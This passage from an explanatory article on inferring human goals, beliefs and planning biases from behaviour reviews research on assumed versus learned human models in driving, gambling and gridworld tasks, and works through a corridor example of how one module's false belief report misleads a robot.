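The claim that the true pair is more complex is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann give only qualitative arguments for it. The results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as changing a sign take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair had the shortest program, but only if they already knew the true pair.

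### What can separate the explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, because observation alone can't supply them. They argue that people must share such assumptions, since we routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and our judgments often agree.

Many of the systems in the table make this assumption in the planner. The noisy-rational formula uses the product β · Q, which stays the same if β and Q both change sign, so requiring β to be positive excludes the reversed planner. The observer may still mistake a failure of planning for a desire. The search-and-rescue model also assumes at first that people prefer nearer goals, and this assumption can remain after training where actions don't distinguish between goals.

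Labels are another way to separate the parts. Doering and colleagues rely on labels from their simulator and don't claim that behaviour alone identifies beliefs and desires. They also assume that a pedestrian's beliefs and desires don't affect each other and have no common cause, which is true in their simulator. But a real person who dislikes a café that was closed may never check whether it has reopened, so their dislike helps keep them believing it is still closed when it isn't.

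An observer can also narrow the possible explanations by finding out what the person believes. Leonardo and the food-truck model do this by working out what the person can see. If the observer knows that someone has read the "open" sign, it only has to decide whether they prefer the far café or planned badly.

People can also say what they were thinking. If the person says, "I thought it was closed", a false belief becomes a much more likely explanation. Mangalindan and colleagues treat a partner's messages and moves together as evidence about the hidden picture. But speaking is also an action, so the argument about reversed planners still applies. Someone might consistently say the opposite of what they believe. Language helps because the assumption that people say what they mean is usually easier to defend than the assumption that they plan well.

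A known bias can make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so their movements don't show which reward they value more. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the reward they value more. To learn from this, the observer has to know that the person is an optimist.

### Assumed and learned models of a driver

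Every assumption about people is somewhat wrong, so designers need to know when learning works better. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019), tested this with simulated cars. A robot car starts behind a human driver and does best if it makes the driver move over while hardly leaving its own lane.

The researchers compared three approaches. In the first, the robot assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of known features, such as forward progress and distance from other cars, and learns only the weights. In the second, a neural network learns to predict the driver's movements without assuming anything about what the driver wants. In the third, the robot learns to act by trial and error, without predicting the driver.

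The first approach earned the highest reward when the driver behaved exactly as it assumes. The neural network earned almost as much, but needed about a hundred times as much data, including data from its own interactions with the driver. A network trained only on recordings made beforehand never learned to pass. Trial and error took several orders of magnitude more data than the other approaches and still did worse.

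The researchers then changed the driver in seven ways without changing the assumed model.

| How the driver differs from the assumed model | Result |
|---|---|
| Has blind spots | Assumed model stays ahead |
| Dislikes having cars in their blind spots | Assumed model stays ahead |
| Swerves early to avoid another car | Assumed model stays ahead |
| Accelerates and turns less sharply | Assumed model stays ahead |
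| Minds some directions of approach more than others | Network overtakes after 900 samples |
| Plans one step ahead instead of five | Network overtakes after 500 samples |
| Panics and stops when a car comes close behind | Network does much better |

With the short-sighted driver, the robot using the assumed model settled on changing lanes completely after about 250 samples. At that point, the robot using the network still hit the other car. By 2,500 samples, the robot using the network had learned to force the driver out of the shared lane, while the robot using the assumed model still changed lanes.

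The first three rows are weaker evidence for the assumed model than they seem. The robot was almost never in the driver's blind spot, and early swerving made no difference because the cars started in the same lane. The assumed model had a clearer advantage when the robot met a new kind of driver. The researchers trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the seven altered ones, and the assumed model did better with every one.

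Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) revised the study under the same title and reached a different conclusion. They realised that many wrong predictions still led to the right plan in the original task, because the driver usually moved out of the way. In the new task, the robot starts ahead of the driver and has to merge in front of the driver because trucks block the other lanes.

The assumed model did well from the start. The network didn't improve, even when the robot collected its own data. At first the network predicted that the driver wouldn't react to a merge, so the robot let the driver pass, and the data never included the driver's reaction to a merge. The network matched the assumed model only when the researchers gave it data from a robot that already followed the best plan, and even then it needed about ten times as much data.

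With altered drivers, the network usually caught up with the assumed model but did not outperform it. The assumed model remained competitive because of an error. It predicted that an aggressive driver would slow down more than they did, so the robot merged, which earned more reward over the whole drive. With an accurate prediction, the robot's planner would not have merged, because it looked only a few steps ahead. Swamy and colleagues still expect networks to do better in general if they have enough suitable data.

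Later work confirms that a more accurate model of a person isn't always more useful. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) found a mismatch between how closely a model resembled human behaviour and how well a robot performed after training with it. The mismatch took different forms in highway driving and in handing over objects. The models' rankings also depended on how the researchers represented the movements.

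Carroll et al. (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning About Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied agents that cooperate with people. When paired with a simulated human, agents trained with copies of themselves did worse than agents designed to play with that partner. But a planning algorithm benefited from accounting for the human only when it had the exact model of its partner. The same pattern appeared with real people, though it was weaker.

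Research on people's choices between gambles shows learned models overtaking hand-written ones as the amount of data grows. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition in which researchers had 90 pairs of gambles to learn from. Models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine-learning models did better than psychological theories. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network predicted choices better than every existing psychological theory.

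A combination of the two approaches did just as well. In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is

Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u(xᵢ) is how much the person values it. Researchers can keep this formula and train a neural network to supply u. A model that mixed several classic theories matched the unconstrained network on the full data and reached a high level of accuracy with far less of it.

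### Learning how someone plans

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether learning an actor's planner helps an observer infer what the actor wants. They simulated 12 kinds of actor on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Six had no random noise: an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one and two that gave too much weight to immediate rewards. The other six were noisy versions of these.

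The learned planner was a neural network structured like a planning algorithm. The first method trained it on 7,000 examples in which the observer knew the rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second method, the observer knew none of the actors' rewards. This method first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together.

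The researchers scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring what percentage of the highest possible true reward the plan earned. The table divides the 12 actors into two groups of six and gives the average percentage for each group.

| Observer's model of the planner | Actors without noise | Actors with noise | All actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates an optimal planner | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
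| Network that imitates a noisy-rational planner | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network that learns without known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact algorithm that assumes near-optimal planning | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Among the networks, learning the planner did better on average than assuming one, but Shah and colleagues say this benefit was much smaller than the loss from using a network instead of an exact algorithm. For the optimal actor, the exact algorithm recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87%.

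The loss from using a network was larger only for the actors without noise. The exact algorithm beat both learned planners on all six of these actors, although its assumption was wrong for five of them. When the actor was the noisy version of the optimal planner, the exact algorithm recovered only 8.7%. It could handle several biases, but not random actions, which it modelled as deliberate. Allowing for noise in a hand-coded planner may therefore help more than describing every bias.

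The researchers also trained a planner and the rewards together without first teaching the planner to be nearly optimal. This version predicted actions better than any of the others. For the optimal actor, it got 72.4% of actions right in new grids where only the walls had changed, while the other networks got 60–64%. But it recovered only 2.6% of the reward. The exact algorithm predicted 25.7% of the same actor's actions and recovered 98.1% of the reward. (Several actions are often equally good, which makes an exact match difficult.)

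This experiment produced the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The network learned a planner and rewards that together predicted the actor's behavior well, but the rewards didn't match what the actor wanted. Testing its predictions in new grids did not reveal the problem. An assistant that relied on those rewards would have been almost useless.

All the actors were simulated, and each used the same planner on every grid. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

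### When one module misleads the next

A modular system can also go wrong when only one module makes a mistake. Suppose a robot watches someone in an office corridor who is equally likely to want the kitchen or the print room. The kitchen door is a few steps to the left. The print room is to the right, and so is a much longer route to the kitchen. The kitchen door is locked, and the person knows this from reading a notice. The robot didn't see them read it, so its belief module reports that they think the door is unlocked.

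The person wants the kitchen and sets off to the right. The robot's planner uses the noisy-rational formula from the first section, with β = 1, and counts a step in the wrong direction as two extra steps. The table shows the probability that the robot assigns to the print room, which is the wrong goal.

| What the belief module reports | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
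| The person knows the door is locked | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The person thinks it is unlocked | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 90% chance that they think it is unlocked, 10% that they know it is locked | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

If the robot has the person's belief right, the steps don't favor either goal, because someone with that belief would go right to reach either room. If it has the belief wrong, it expects someone who wants the kitchen to go left, so each step to the right seems to be strong evidence for the print room. More evidence then makes the robot more confident in the wrong goal, even though the planner and Bayes' rule both work correctly.

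The last row shows how a module can limit the harm from a false report by giving a probability. However many steps the person takes, the robot's confidence in the print room never rises above 0.91. Take the scores from the earlier corridor example (1 for opening the right door, −10 for the wrong one and 0 for waiting). If the robot treats the false report as certain, its expected score for opening the print room after two steps is about 0.80, so it opens the wrong door. If it allows for a 10% chance of error, the expected score is about −0.15, so it waits.

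### The case for training everything together

An end-to-end network could learn to avoid the mistake in the corridor. If people often walk to the right and end up in the kitchen, a network trained to predict destinations can learn this pattern without knowing about the notice. It doesn't need labels for beliefs, and it can use clues the designers never thought of, such as an empty mug in someone's hand. With enough data, it isn't limited by a false assumption about how people plan.

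Training the parts together also accounts for how their errors interact. In the revised driving study, the robot's wrong prediction about the aggressive driver made up for its short-sighted planning. A designer who replaced only the driver model with a more accurate one could have made the robot perform worse. Being able to replace one module at a time is therefore less useful than it appears, unless the designer retests the whole system.

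Supporters of modular designs can reply that a robot rarely has enough data of the right kind. The driving network needed 10 to 100 times as much data as the assumed model, and some of it had to come from a robot that was already interacting with people. A household robot can't make thousands of mistakes in someone's kitchen while it learns. The assumed model also worked better with drivers who differed from those in its training data.

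The bottleneck in BDIBottleneck did not reliably improve accuracy, so this reply depends on the assumptions built into a modular system as well as its division into parts. In the driving study, the robot could merge early on because its designers had built in the assumption that drivers avoid collisions. A modular network without this assumption would have had to learn it too.

The other reply is that the ambiguity between planner and reward does no harm if the system only has to predict someone's next move. In that case, an end-to-end network avoids the problem altogether. An assistant also needs to know which outcome the person wants. Designers could train an assistant end-to-end on people's ratings of its help, but those ratings are labels for what people want, so the designers would still be using more than behaviour to resolve the ambiguity.

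In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) defend explicit beliefs and goals for a different reason. They survey learned components in software agents and criticise "eliminativism", their term for the trend of treating such concepts as unnecessary. They think this trend makes reliable systems harder to engineer, although it may do no harm in simple systems with few agents. Their survey covers how an agent represents its own beliefs and goals, so it doesn't show that explicitly separating the two improves a model of another person.

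A module can be partly learned and partly written by hand. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning from data and using known human biases, and Swamy and colleagues suggest relying on assumptions while data are scarce and allowing more flexibility later. In the corridor example, the designers could keep the hand-coded rule that people believe what they last saw, and have the robot learn how often people know things that it didn't see them find out. The 10% in the last row of the table is one such rate, which the robot could estimate by occasionally asking people whether they know about a locked door.
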